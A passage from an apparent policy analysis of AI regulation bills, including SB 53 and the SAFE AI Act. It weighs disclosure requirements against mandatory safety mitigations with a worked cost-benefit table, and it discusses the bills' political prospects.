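| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator sets them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

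Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. One political scientist told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto any AI regulation, while another thought some Republicans might now support it.

### What a cheaper rule gives up

SB 53 answers the complaint about cost fairly well, since it spares small companies and does not delay releases. But it is cheap to comply with largely because it does not require developers to make anything safer, and the most useful safety measures are expensive in themselves. Total compliance costs include both paperwork and mitigation, so a law can look inefficient because it gets developers to adopt expensive mitigations.

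The firm in the earlier liability example could spend $5 million a year on a mitigation that prevents $7.5 million of expected harm. Suppose a disclosure law would cost each such firm $0.5 million a year in paperwork and lead some of them to build the mitigation. Suppose also that a law requiring the mitigation would cost each firm $1 million a year in paperwork and lead all of them to build it. The table shows the yearly average per firm.

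| Law | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, and one firm in ten builds the mitigation | $1 million | $0.75 million | –$0.25 million |
| Disclosure, and three firms in ten build it | $2 million | $2.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Mandatory mitigation | $6 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Mandatory mitigation for firms whose systems can do less harm | $6 million | $3 million | –$3 million |

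In the first row, the disclosure law costs the least but is still a waste of money because too few firms respond to it. The mandatory rule costs six times as much and does the most good, but only if the regulator applies it to the firms whose systems can do more harm. If the regulator applies it to firms whose systems can do less harm, it is the worst option, and the critics would be right to oppose it.

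A regulator can't apply a mandatory rule well without knowing which systems are dangerous and which mitigations work. Amodei originally argued for transparency on the grounds that disclosure would supply that knowledge. That is a reasonable argument for starting with a light rule, but it also means the rule should be judged by whether it produces the knowledge. SB 53 missed one of the most informative incidents of its first year, so California would need to require better reports before it could rely on them to decide what to make mandatory.
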